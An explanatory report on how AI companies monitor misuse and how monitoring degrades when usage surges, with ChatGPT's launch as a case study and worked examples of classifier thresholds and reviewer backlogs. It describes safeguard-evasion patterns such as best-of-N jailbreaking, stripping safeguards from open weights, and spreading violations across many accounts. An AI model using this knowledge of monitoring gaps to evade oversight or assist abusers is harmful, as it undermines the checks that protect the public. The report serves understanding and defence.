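# What happens to safety monitoring when an AI release is far more popular than expected

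## How AI companies watch for misuse

Companies that offer AI models to the public try to find and stop harmful use, a practice called abuse monitoring. They record requests, run automated checks, have staff read the suspicious cases and cut off people who break the rules. The harms include spam, fraud, malware, sexual images of children, covert propaganda, planned violence and help with biological weapons.

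Monitoring has limited capacity. Before a release, the company estimates how many people will use the model and what they will use it for, and provides checks and staff to match. That estimate can be badly wrong, as OpenAI's was when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. How well the monitoring works after that depends on its parts, and first of all on whether the company still runs the model itself.

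### Hosted services, APIs and released weights

A trained model consists of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its maker's involvement.

In a hosted service such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, the company that made the model runs it on its own computers, and users send text over the internet and get text back. Every request passes through those computers, so the company can record, limit or stop use. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, impose rate limits (caps on how much one user may do in a given time), detect anomalous activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

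Developers reach the same hosted models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. A firm with a homework app, for instance, passes pupils' questions to the model and shows them the answers. The model's maker receives each request but may not know which pupil wrote it, because its customer is the firm. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity from a developer who uses no identifiers, it may suspend access for the developer's entire organisation. If an app without identifiers suddenly becomes popular, the model's maker could have to choose between tolerating one abuser and cutting off all of the app's users.

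When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it loses the powers a host would have over the downloaded copies. Users can trivially disable safety tools shipped with the weights, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove their safeguards. Another company that hosts a downloaded model can still monitor its own customers, but the original developer has no traffic from these copies to monitor, however many people run them.

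### One request through the monitoring chain

When someone types a request into a hosted chatbot, the company first records the request and the answer. How long it keeps them matters because some abuse is visible only across multiple messages. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, even for business customers whose contracts had promised no storage.

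Companies also use classifiers, which are automated systems that score a request, an output or an account for likely rule-breaking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are Claude models with special instructions or training. Several can run at once, each looking for one type of harm. For images of child sexual abuse, companies can also use a simpler method, in which software reduces an uploaded picture to a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. This works only for pictures already in the database. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such material. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new images (Anthropic, 2026).

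Scoring can happen at three moments:

- **Before the answer.** Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers API requests to GPT-5 and later models, the company may hold back an answer while it runs additional checks. If the request fails them, the user gets no text at all. During such a delay, OpenAI may offer the user a faster but possibly less capable model.
- **During the answer.** Anthropic's classifiers run while the conversation continues. If one detects an apparent attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply altogether.
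- **After the answer.** Anthropic also runs what it calls offline classification, separately from the live exchange, to find successful jailbreaks.

When traffic surges, checks that run before or during an answer have to keep pace, or users wait. Checks that run afterwards can fall hours behind without anyone outside the company noticing, but by then any harmful answer has already reached the user.

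A score for one message is weak evidence of misuse, so companies combine it with what else they know about the account. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to monitor risky activity such as hacking, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse that no single interaction would show. Anthropic also compares sudden spikes in an account's activity with typical use.

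If the result looks bad enough, the system flags the item for blocking or a closer look. Flagged items go to human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. In OpenAI's child-safety work, human experts review material only after a classifier has flagged it. Reviewers in such a system correct false alarms but rarely see what the classifiers missed. User reports, which OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists as a separate source of cases, are one way to find this missed material.

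For some business customers, human review of flagged activity is moving from the AI company to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage and flags go to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar design, in which OpenAI learns the type of activity involved but its staff cannot read the content. Prompt review of a flag then depends partly on the customer's staffing.

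The last step is to act on misuse. The mildest action is a refusal, which may come from the model's own training without any classifier. Stronger actions include warnings, restrictions and bans, and OpenAI may also ban a person's other accounts. On the API, an organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Banned users can appeal, which creates more work for reviewers.

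Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) had reported for the previous six months. Appeals rose about as steeply, from 52,000 to 398,000. Successful appeals rose from 1,700 to 42,000, or from roughly one in thirty appeals to one in ten. This suggests that more of the bans were mistaken, though the mix of people appealing may have changed too. Ban totals are a poor measure of misuse, since Anthropic also bans accounts that people open from countries it does not serve.

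In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The following February, police allege, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed that the suspect had also used a second account, which the company's system for detecting returning offenders had missed. She wrote that OpenAI would now refer the first account to the police under its revised criteria. She mentioned no backlog or shortage of reviewers. The failures she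 described, a referral threshold that was too high and a missed link between two accounts, can occur even when usage is low.

### Investigators and incident response

Some abuse consists entirely of requests that look innocent. A voter and a foreign government employee who runs fake American accounts may use almost the same words to ask for a post supporting a candidate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls such requests the gray zone and also includes translation, code editing and website building in it.

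Companies employ investigators for such cases. Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, said in a talk that OpenAI (2026) posted in June that the team's job is to catch what the other systems have missed. The team looks at behaviour, including the language of the prompts, the time zone and what else the user tells the model. It exposed one group that prompted ChatGPT in Chinese, during Beijing office hours, to write posts in which supposed Americans complained about data centres and electricity prices. Before acting, an investigator has to present the evidence to colleagues, test innocent explanations and get internal approval.

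Investigations are slow and cover few cases. OpenAI had identified 61 operations in a little over two years, while Anthropic was banning millions of accounts. AI agents now do much of the searching. One OpenAI investigator leaves them running overnight and has about five possible cases to review in the morning. Large operations can also be easier to spot. One that OpenAI stopped in 2024 stood out because it ran what appeared to be hundreds of social media accounts through a single API connection. The ban took it offline for about ten weeks.

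When the fault lies in the model or its safeguards, banning individual users will not fix it. The company then turns to incident response, which covers noticing a harmful failure, containing it, repairing it and reporting it. Anthropic pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, hires firms to watch public forums and black markets, and keeps a range of rapid responses ready. A company can also roll back a released model or feature, replacing it with an earlier version. All of this depends on the same monitoring, because someone has to notice the failure first.

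### What runs out

Unexpected demand can exceed what a company's computing power, software tools or trained staff can handle. Companies rarely publish how long each takes to expand, so outsiders can only estimate it.

Computing power is the most direct constraint. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while adding as little computation as possible. In its tests, the classifiers guarding against weapons information added a "moderate" amount to the cost of running the model. If every request gets the same checks, doubling the requests roughly doubles the checking, which uses hardware the chatbot also needs. A company with spare machines can probably reassign them within hours. Renting more may take weeks or months, and building a data centre usually takes more than a year.

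Monitoring software includes classifiers, case queues, systems that link accounts and programs that carry out bans. Staff can change a classifier's score threshold in minutes, but a classifier for a new kind of abuse probably takes weeks because it needs examples, training and testing. A new monitoring system takes months. Anthropic's storage rule took effect in June 2026, but many customers in regulated industries found it hard to accept. An alternative that keeps records in the customer's own cloud was due to become broadly available that autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable 5 and 5.1 models with no stored records.

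Human reviewers are harder to add because they need to learn the policies, and companies limit who may read private conversations. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older account, already describes a growing team and a queue that ranks cases for human review by priority. Hiring and training a general reviewer likely takes one to several months, but someone who can recognise a foreign propaganda operation may have spent a decade learning to do so. Using AI agents to sort cases eases the shortage of reviewers but requires more computing power, which may be scarce during the same surge in use.

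### More users, other uses, other places

A release can surprise its maker in three ways, and they strain different things.

In the simplest case, a release attracts more users than planned, but they use it roughly as the company expected. The existing classifiers and policies still fit, but the company has too little hardware and too few reviewers for the volume. Adding more of both in time would solve most of the problem.

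New kinds of use are harder to monitor because they can get past existing checks even when traffic is light. While testing a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the feature could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, it built new detection methods and an option to switch the feature off for suspicious accounts. If the testers had missed the problem, extra servers would have helped little, because they would only have run the old checks faster.

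People may also use a release in places or languages that the company did not prepare for. Reviewers have to understand the conversation, users in crisis need a helpline in their own country, and police referrals need a contact who can act on them. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement and more local helplines. By then ChatGPT had been available for more than three years, and Canada is a rich, largely English-speaking neighbour of the company's home country. OpenAI may well have been less prepared for smaller countries and less common languages.

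## Usage records and account abuse in ChatGPT's first months

OpenAI expected a small audience when it opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, but the audience was very large. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could in principle have examined any request, but for the first several months its staff often could not tell who was using its models or what for.

### A launch planned for 100,000 users

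In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told employees to put a free chatbot online in two weeks, as Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023. The executives worried that a rival would release one first. OpenAI did not plan to release its newest model, GPT-4, until 2023, so the employees used an updated version of an older model.

*Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, a November 2023 Atlantic article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, reports that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week (quoted in Willison, 2023). The highest guess was 100,000, and OpenAI had provisioned its servers for that number. Many employees who were not working on the launch, including some in safety roles, did not realise that it had happened. Five days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users.

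The story of the bets comes from a single employee. Evan Morikawa, who managed the engineers behind ChatGPT, remembered more anticipation. In a 2023 talk covered by The Stack, he recalled internal buzz about the product possibly going viral, and concern that OpenAI would run out of GPUs, the processors that run its models. But nobody could work out how many servers or reviewers to prepare from a feeling that the product might go viral. For monitoring, the more worrying detail is that some safety staff did not know about the launch. Others in safety may well have worked on it, but those who did not know could not prepare for abuse.

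It is uncertain how fast ChatGPT grew after its first week. The widely quoted figure of 100 million users in two months was an estimate of monthly users in January 2023. Analysts at the bank UBS based it on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. At about the same time Roose, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, reported more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. Different definitions of a "user" probably don't explain the whole gap, because UBS also estimated about 13 million different visitors a day, and a site cannot have fewer visits than visitors. Roose's figure seems more likely to be right, since his sources apparently knew OpenAI's own numbers. Even 30 million users was 300 times the number OpenAI had provisioned for.

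OpenAI was only starting to measure its audience. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company hired an outside firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial. Turley said his colleagues had until then cared whether a demonstration impressed people, and some asked why it mattered if anyone used it.

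Turley wanted these figures to improve the product. A safety team needs them too, although the figures would not have shown what people asked ChatGPT to do. A thousand scam accounts would be an emergency on a service with 100,000 users, but they would make up a much smaller share of the traffic on one with 30 million.

### Server load and the monitoring tool

OpenAI's engineers have described their trouble with servers in detail. Much less is public about the tools that its safety staff used.

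At first the engineers judged how busy their machines were by GPU utilisation, which measures whether a processor is doing any calculation in a given period. Morikawa explained why this misled them in *Scaling ChatGPT*, written for the newsletter author Gergely. To avoid repeating work for every new word, ChatGPT keeps intermediate results from a conversation in a KV cache in the GPU's fast memory. When the memory fills up, the system deletes the oldest results, and if the user returns to that conversation, the GPU has to recompute them. A GPU could therefore look fully busy while redoing old work. The engineers eventually tracked how full the cache was and how many requests each GPU handled at once.

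OpenAI could find no more GPUs to buy or rent, so ChatGPT's message "We are at capacity" was literally true. Morikawa said in LeadDev's *How OpenAI fought off security threats and GPU shortages to scale ChatGPT* (2023) that growth would have been even faster without the shortage. The shortage may have helped the safety staff a little, since people whom ChatGPT turned away could not misuse it, but this is an inference. OpenAI limited use because it lacked hardware, not to give its monitoring time to catch up.

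Server measurements are almost useless for detecting misuse, because a GPU needs about the same memory to write a school essay as to write a fraudulent email of the same length. OpenAI had a separate traffic-monitoring tool to see how people were using its models. Hao and Warzel reported that this tool failed repeatedly as traffic surged and the servers crashed. When it worked, it gave employees too little detail to understand what users were doing. Safety teams worked on making ChatGPT refuse more kinds of abusive requests but struggled to build a function that would automatically ban people who kept making them.

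The lack of automatic bans mattered because a refusal alone does little to stop an abuser, who can reword the request and try again as often as the rate limit allows. To ban repeat offenders automatically, a company has to reliably record each violation against an account and block the account when the total passes a threshold. If the recording fails for an afternoon, that afternoon's violations aren't counted, and a persistent abuser may look like someone who broke a rule once. Without automatic bans, staff have to find and ban accounts by hand, which takes more of their time as the number of users grows.

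OpenAI meanwhile released a paid version of ChatGPT in February 2023. In March, it gave outside developers API access to the model behind ChatGPT, and two weeks later it released GPT-4. A bug also exposed some users' data that month. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* that people could use its models for free in most of the world, through a subscription, or in applications that other developers built.

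Three employees told Hao and Warzel that the new products made the monitoring problem worse. The tool gave staff only a limited view of which products the API traffic was coming from. If a hundred apps sent requests through the API and one was a front for a scam, staff who could see only the total traffic would know that something was wrong, but not which app to cut off.

Hao and Warzel's article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to *The Saga at OpenAI*, for which Tech Policy Press interviewed Hao. Their article is the best public evidence that the monitoring itself failed, rather than the servers. It does not give the length of the outage or the number of abusers who escaped a ban. More abuse probably got through than would have with working tools, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much more.

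### Fraudulent accounts

OpenAI gave new users a free credit to try its models. On December 2, 2022, two days after ChatGPT's launch, the security company Checkmarx told OpenAI about a flaw in its sign-up process. Checkmarx's *OpenAI Allowed “Unlimited” Credit on New Accounts* reports that the credit was worth about $7 and that OpenAI tried to stop people from collecting it twice by requiring a phone number that no other account had used. Because of the flaw, OpenAI's system could treat one number as many, so someone with a single phone could open many accounts and collect the credit on each.

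OpenAI replied on December 6 that it was investigating. On March 1, 2023, a day after Checkmarx asked for an update, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. That was 89 days after the report, although the fix may have come sooner. Checkmarx was pleased with how OpenAI handled the matter and did not report that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

Hao and Warzel reported that fraud surged on the API platform as users created accounts in bulk to collect the credits. If OpenAI had closed the Checkmarx flaw by March 1, any later fraud must have relied on something else, perhaps a supply of cheap phone numbers. Stopping the fraud became a top priority, and OpenAI reassigned members of its already small trust-and-safety staff from other kinds of abuse to work on it. Some employees struggled with their mental health under the strain.

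OpenAI wanted to stop losing revenue, but it also wanted to stop people from evading bans by opening new accounts, which is a safety problem. If a new account takes a minute to create, a banned user can return in a minute. Extra accounts also weaken rate limits, because a person with 50 accounts can send 50 times as many requests as the limit allows one user. They make violation counts less reliable too, because one person's violations are split among several accounts. If a company bans accounts at the fifth violation, a person with 20 accounts can break the rules 80 times, four times on each, before losing any of them.

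So the reassignment was defensible, but it took employees away from other work while traffic was still growing. Hao and Warzel did not report what that work was. It is unclear whether the fraud work prevented more harm than the neglected work would have, and OpenAI may not have been able to tell either, given the state of its monitoring tool.

Fraudulent sign-ups remain a problem across the industry. Blockport's *One in Six New AI Accounts Appear Fraudulent, Stripe Says* reports an estimate by Patrick Collison, who heads the payments company Stripe, that about one in six new accounts on some AI platforms is fraudulent. Collison gave this rough figure on a podcast, and Stripe sells fraud protection. In a 2026 forum discussion, MyNameIsNickT, apparently an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company checks visitors for bots, scraping and fraud partly to keep offering free access, even to people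 who have not logged in. The commenter added that their team tries to reserve scarce GPUs for real users and tracks how often the checks affect legitimate users and how much they slow the page.

### Telling a surge from an attack

ChatGPT's first day went well until about midnight in San Francisco, when traffic jumped and its answers slowed down. The engineers suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which someone uses many computers to flood a service with requests until ordinary users cannot get through. The requests turned out to come from Japan, where it was late afternoon and people had discovered ChatGPT, according to nrasadi's (2023) notes on Morikawa's talk.

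The engineers' suspicion was reasonable, because sudden popularity and organised abuse look similar in traffic data, which typically show how many requests arrive, when, and from which accounts and network addresses. In both cases the number of requests jumps, most of the accounts are new, and many connect from places the company has rarely seen before. Thousands of accounts may share one network address because a fraudster controls them all, or because they belong to students at one university. The text of the requests can also mislead, since the same prompt may arrive 10,000 times from one program or from 10,000 people who saw it on social media.

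Companies usually detect account abuse by comparing current traffic with normal traffic, but a product in its first week has no normal traffic. ChatGPT gained an average of 200,000 users a day over its first five days. Ordinary growth will trigger an alarm set to go off whenever traffic doubles, but if engineers raise the threshold, they will miss smaller attacks. Growth also makes abuse of a fixed size harder to notice. An operation that sends 20,000 requests a day is easy to see on a graph when the service handles 100,000, because it makes up a fifth of the traffic, but it makes up only 0.4 percent when the service handles five million.

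Had OpenAI blocked the traffic from Japan as an attack, it would have shut out a whole country of genuine users. A company that mistakes an attack for popularity may use its last spare GPUs to answer the attacker's requests.

Later outages were no easier for outsiders to diagnose from their symptoms. On November 8, 2023, users again saw messages that ChatGPT was at capacity. *ChatGPT went down due to DDoS attack, not its popularity* (BTW Media, 2023) reports that this time OpenAI pointed to unusual traffic that looked like a DDoS attack. On February 19, 2025, many users got blank answers for about an hour and a half. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) attributes the problem to a surge caused by a misconfigured internal experiment, and says the company restored service by temporarily turning away free users. Both incidents were on the server side, and it is unknown whether they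 also disrupted the checks for misuse.

One group of early abusers was easier to identify. ChatGPT's web page communicates with OpenAI's servers through an internal API. Shortly after the launch, some people worked out how this API operated and began sending it requests from their own software. According to The Stack, an engineer noticed requests whose technical details did not quite match those sent by OpenAI's own page.

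OpenAI's security team added an instruction to the start of each of the group's prompts, telling the model to answer in the voice of a cat. Morikawa told LeadDev that the team did not block the group because blocked attackers would know at once and adapt. Team members then joined the group's chat on Discord, a messaging platform, and watched its members realise what had happened. One of the attackers sent the team suggestions for better cat answers.

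Detection depended partly on luck, because an engineer happened to notice the signature of the group's software. A more careful group could have copied the web page's signature and blended in with other users. The published accounts do not explain what the group wanted. OpenAI did not yet sell API access to ChatGPT's model, so the group's members may have been fraudsters or impatient developers, and the signature alone could not have shown which. A small team could watch one Discord channel, but not hundreds. OpenAI had about 30 engineers when ChatGPT launched, and Morikawa's colleagues were trying to keep the team small.

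### Learning from public use

OpenAI defended releasing models before it understood every way that people might abuse them. Morikawa told the same conference that the company's staff and researchers could not possibly identify every avenue of misuse, and that working iteratively with users had been one of its most important ways to find and fix safety problems. *Our approach to AI safety*, a statement that OpenAI published in April 2023, also argued that laboratory testing cannot predict everything, so a company has to learn from real-world use.

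ChatGPT's first months support part of this, because some problems only appear when a product is open and popular. A closed test with a few hundred invited users would probably not have attracted people who open accounts in bulk, because they need a service that anyone can join. It would not have produced a midnight surge from Japan either.

But a company can learn only from use that it can see. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, has argued that the company built too little capacity to see how people were using its models. If he is right, the public took on the risks of an early release while OpenAI learned only some of what was supposed to justify them. His criticism fits what Hao and Warzel's sources said about the monitoring tool. Both accounts come from people who worked at OpenAI, and neither includes data that an outsider could check.

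OpenAI probably learned more about some kinds of misuse than others. People who tricked ChatGPT into breaking its rules often posted the results online, where employees could read them without any monitoring tool, while people who used it to write phishing emails had good reason to keep quiet. A company with weak records will therefore hear much more about misuse done for show than for profit.

It is hard to build classifiers for specific harms before anyone knows how people will misuse a product, but this is a much weaker excuse for what OpenAI lacked in early 2023. Keeping a monitoring tool running, counting violations per account and recording which product a request came from are useful whatever the abuse turns out to be. OpenAI also had experience hosting models, having sold API access to earlier ones since 2020. Its best excuse is that two weeks is very little time to rebuild monitoring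 software, especially for a launch that employees expected to draw 100,000 people at most. But OpenAI set that timetable, and it released a paid version, an API and GPT-4 within four months while the tool still lagged.

### What OpenAI has detected since

OpenAI's monitoring has improved. In its 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's history of violations and warns the user. Its safety teams had struggled to build a very similar system in 2023.

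In February 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on the abusers it had caught. A year later, in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), it credited AI tools with helping its investigators. By October 2025, the company had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

The abuse cases OpenAI now reports are far more complex than a client with the wrong signature. In February 2026 it reported banning romance scammers, people posing as law firms and US officials, and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). One influence operation had tried to smear Japan's first female prime minister.

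That August, OpenAI banned a cluster of Russian accounts that promoted an organisation called the International Burke Institute, Fortune (2026) reported. Some posts appeared under the institute's name and others under the names of invented people. Articles on the institute's website contained the word "svetofor", which means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and OpenAI took this as a sign that someone had translated the articles into English. An investigator has to read the material closely, including pages outside ChatGPT, to find a clue like that.

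In another case, a criminal network used ChatGPT to invent online personas and to write and translate messages to its victims. OpenAI found that the network also used it for office work, such as drafting internal announcements and writing about recruitment and staff discipline.

The reports say much less about the abuse OpenAI misses. A count of 40 networks includes only those that somebody found. If the next count is higher, abuse may have grown or detection may have improved, and readers can't tell which from the count alone. To estimate the share it catches, OpenAI would need something like a random sample of accounts, all thoroughly investigated whether or not they had been flagged. The threat reports describe individual cases and don't give such an estimate.

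OpenAI said in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is a scam makes the purpose of the conversation obvious, but a scammer may hide it by asking only for a friendly message in good English. OpenAI could count only the scams it recognised, so the true ratio is probably lower.

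OpenAI also sees only its own part of an operation. Its investigation of a scam network that offered fake online jobs began with a tip from Meta. Some victims seem to have paid money, but OpenAI could not verify what happened outside its own tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) noted that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. Some groups also spread their work over several AI models. In the October 2025 report, OpenAI described a likely Russian influence operation that had come back after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. A second ban would not stop the group from using those video models, which OpenAI does not control.

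There isn't even a partial count of misuse for ChatGPT's first months. OpenAI began publishing threat reports more than 14 months after the launch, when the server crashes, monitoring failures and bulk sign-ups had largely ended. Investigators could in theory use today's methods to review old conversations, but only those that OpenAI recorded properly and still has.

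## Classifiers and human reviewers when traffic multiplies

OpenAI's monitoring tool kept breaking down in early 2023, but monitoring can also fall behind when its software works. If traffic grows tenfold, the people who review flagged messages have about ten times as much to read.

### How a backlog grows

Two figures describe how well a classifier works. Its recall is the share of truly harmful items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. Together with the traffic, they determine how much work the reviewers get:

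> Daily flags = harmful items × recall + harmless items × false positive rate

Flags that the reviewers can't read that day join a backlog:

> Daily growth of the backlog = daily flags − daily review capacity

A hypothetical service handles one million messages a day, of which 0.1 percent are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, so it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 5,895 in all. Only about 15 percent of the flags are correct, because harmless messages are so much more common. The company's 30 reviewers can each read 200 flags a day, about one every two and a half minutes, so together they can read 6,000 and keep up.

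If the service becomes ten times as popular with the same mix of messages, the classifier flags 58,950 a day, the reviewers read 6,000, and the backlog grows by 52,950 a day. After a week, the team would need 62 days to clear the backlog, even if no new flags arrived. If reviewers read the oldest flags first, a threat of violence flagged on the seventh day would wait about two months for review. Much smaller growth would also have caused a backlog, because the team had less than 2 percent of its capacity to spare.

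A surge can overwhelm reviewers even if it brings no extra harm. Suppose all nine million additional messages are harmless. The classifier flags 50,895 messages a day, of which 900 are correctly flagged, the same number as before the surge. Reviewers have to find those 900 among almost 50,000 mistaken flags.

### Raising the threshold

The fastest way to shrink the queue is to raise the threshold, the score above which a message counts as flagged. Suppose a higher threshold lowers recall to 50 percent and the false positive rate to 0.01 percent. At ten million messages a day, the classifier then flags 5,000 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones. The total of 5,999 is one fewer than the reviewers can read.

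| | Planned traffic | Ten times the traffic | Ten times the traffic, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags | 5,895 | 58,950 | 5,999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 15% | 83% |
| Daily growth of the backlog | 0 | 52,950 | 0 |
| Harmful messages without a flag | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
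| Harmful messages that reviewers read | 900 | about 916 | 5,000 |

The team keeps up again, but at ten times the traffic the classifier misses 5,000 harmful messages a day, fifty times the original 100.

Still, the stricter threshold is much better than doing nothing. With the old threshold, reviewers who pick flags at random find only about 916 harmful messages a day, because most of what they read is harmless. With the new one, they find 5,000. The company could get the same result by keeping the old threshold and having reviewers read the highest-scoring flags first. The lower-scoring flags would then stay on record, so staff could return to them if the same account caused trouble later.

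With the stricter threshold in place, a company may wrongly conclude that its monitoring has fully recovered, because the backlog has stopped growing, most flags are correct, and reviewers are finding more than five times as many violations as before the surge. These figures don't include the messages that the classifier missed.

The invented numbers are also optimistic. The company can cut false positives fiftyfold while losing less than half of its recall only if most harmful messages look quite different from harmless ones. A stricter threshold would also mostly miss people who are careful to hide their intentions, because those who state them openly tend to get high scores.

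A company can estimate how many more harmful messages a stricter threshold misses by having reviewers read a random sample of the messages just below it. In the example, 52,951 messages a day score between the old threshold and the new one, and 4,000 of them are harmful. The team could read 500 of these in less than a morning and would find about 38 harmful ones, enough to estimate the daily total at 4,000, give or take about 1,200.

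Measuring what the classifier missed all along is far harder. Below the old threshold, only about one message in 10,000 is harmful. To find ten harmful messages, reviewers would have to read almost 100,000, which would take the whole team more than 16 days. They would also read many private conversations that nothing had flagged.

### More reviewers, or less for them to read

The company could also hire 265 more reviewers, bringing the total to the 295 it needs to read 58,950 flags a day. If recruiting and training them takes two months, the backlog will have reached about 3.2 million flags by the time they start. The larger team could read 59,000 flags a day, only 50 more than arrive, so it would need 174 years to clear the backlog. To clear it sooner, the company would have to hire hundreds more people temporarily or leave most of the old flags unread.

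Reviewers might work faster than in this example. According to Iyer's *Transcript* (2024) of a talk by Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, content moderators may make a thousand decisions a day. At that speed, 30 people could read 30,000 flags a day, about half of the total. Willner found the work exhausting and often dull, and compared it to staring at white noise on a television, waiting for something meaningful to appear. In his experience, moderators read the rules once, form a rough idea of them and work from that until they get into trouble.

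Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily make decisions consistent, either. Willner described a test at Facebook in which 12 employees independently decided which images to report as child sexual abuse. They had done this work for a year but agreed only about 40 percent of the time. He also said that workers on Airbnb's outsourced trust-and-safety teams stayed about nine months on average. At that rate, a team of 295 would lose about 33 people a month, and the company would have to keep training replacements after the surge had ended.

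Willner's answer was to use language models for much of this work, because a model can apply a far longer policy than a person can remember. OpenAI now lists reasoning models among its detection tools. Suppose such a model read all 58,950 flags and dismissed 95 percent of the false ones, but also 5 percent of the correct ones. About 11,000 would remain, so the company would need 56 reviewers instead of 295. However, the model would dismiss 450 harmful messages a day that the classifier had caught. Filtering flags with a model is probably still the most practical way to handle a large surge, if the company has the computing power to run it.

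Judging accounts instead of single messages, as companies already do, can also save reviewers some work. With a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, a harmless user who sends 100 messages has a 39 percent chance of getting at least one false flag. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting three or more is only 1.4 percent, so a rule that sends an account to review after three flags would spare most harmless users. But the mistakes often aren't independent, because a crime novelist or an emergency nurse may trigger the same classifier repeatedly. The rule also misses anyone who asks a single dangerous question and leaves.

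OpenAI's reviewers seem to have fallen behind at some point. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages. This is the most direct public evidence of overloaded reviewers at an AI company. The backlog may not have been caused by a surge, since a team can be permanently behind if the company doesn't hire enough people to read what its classifiers flag.

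### Late checks and missing checks

Classifiers may run short of hardware before human reviewers fall behind. OpenAI's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, according to the company's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Real-time checks need enough hardware for the busiest minute of the day, which may be twice as much as average traffic requires.

A company can get by with less hardware if it runs some checks after the model answers, at a quieter hour. This works well against an account that sends spam for weeks, since a check six hours late still prevents most of the harm, but not against a single request for instructions to make a weapon.

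When the hardware can't check every message, the company has to decide what to do with the rest. Suppose the invented service can check six million of its ten million messages. It could block the other four million, which engineers call failing closed. That would stop 4,000 harmful messages and 3,996,000 harmless ones. Or it could fail open and let them all through, relying on the model's training to make it refuse the worst requests. Blocking 999 harmless messages for each harmful one may be justified if the harm is help with a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for spam. It makes sense to fail closed only on the most dangerous topics, but then the company needs a way to recognise messages on those topics that takes little computing power.

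### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on classifiers that guard against misuse of its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, introduced a system to defend against universal jailbreaks, methods of getting around a model's safeguards that work for most forbidden questions in a field. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. The researchers trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", written rules about what to allow.

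Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent in automated tests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, those classifiers also increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant.

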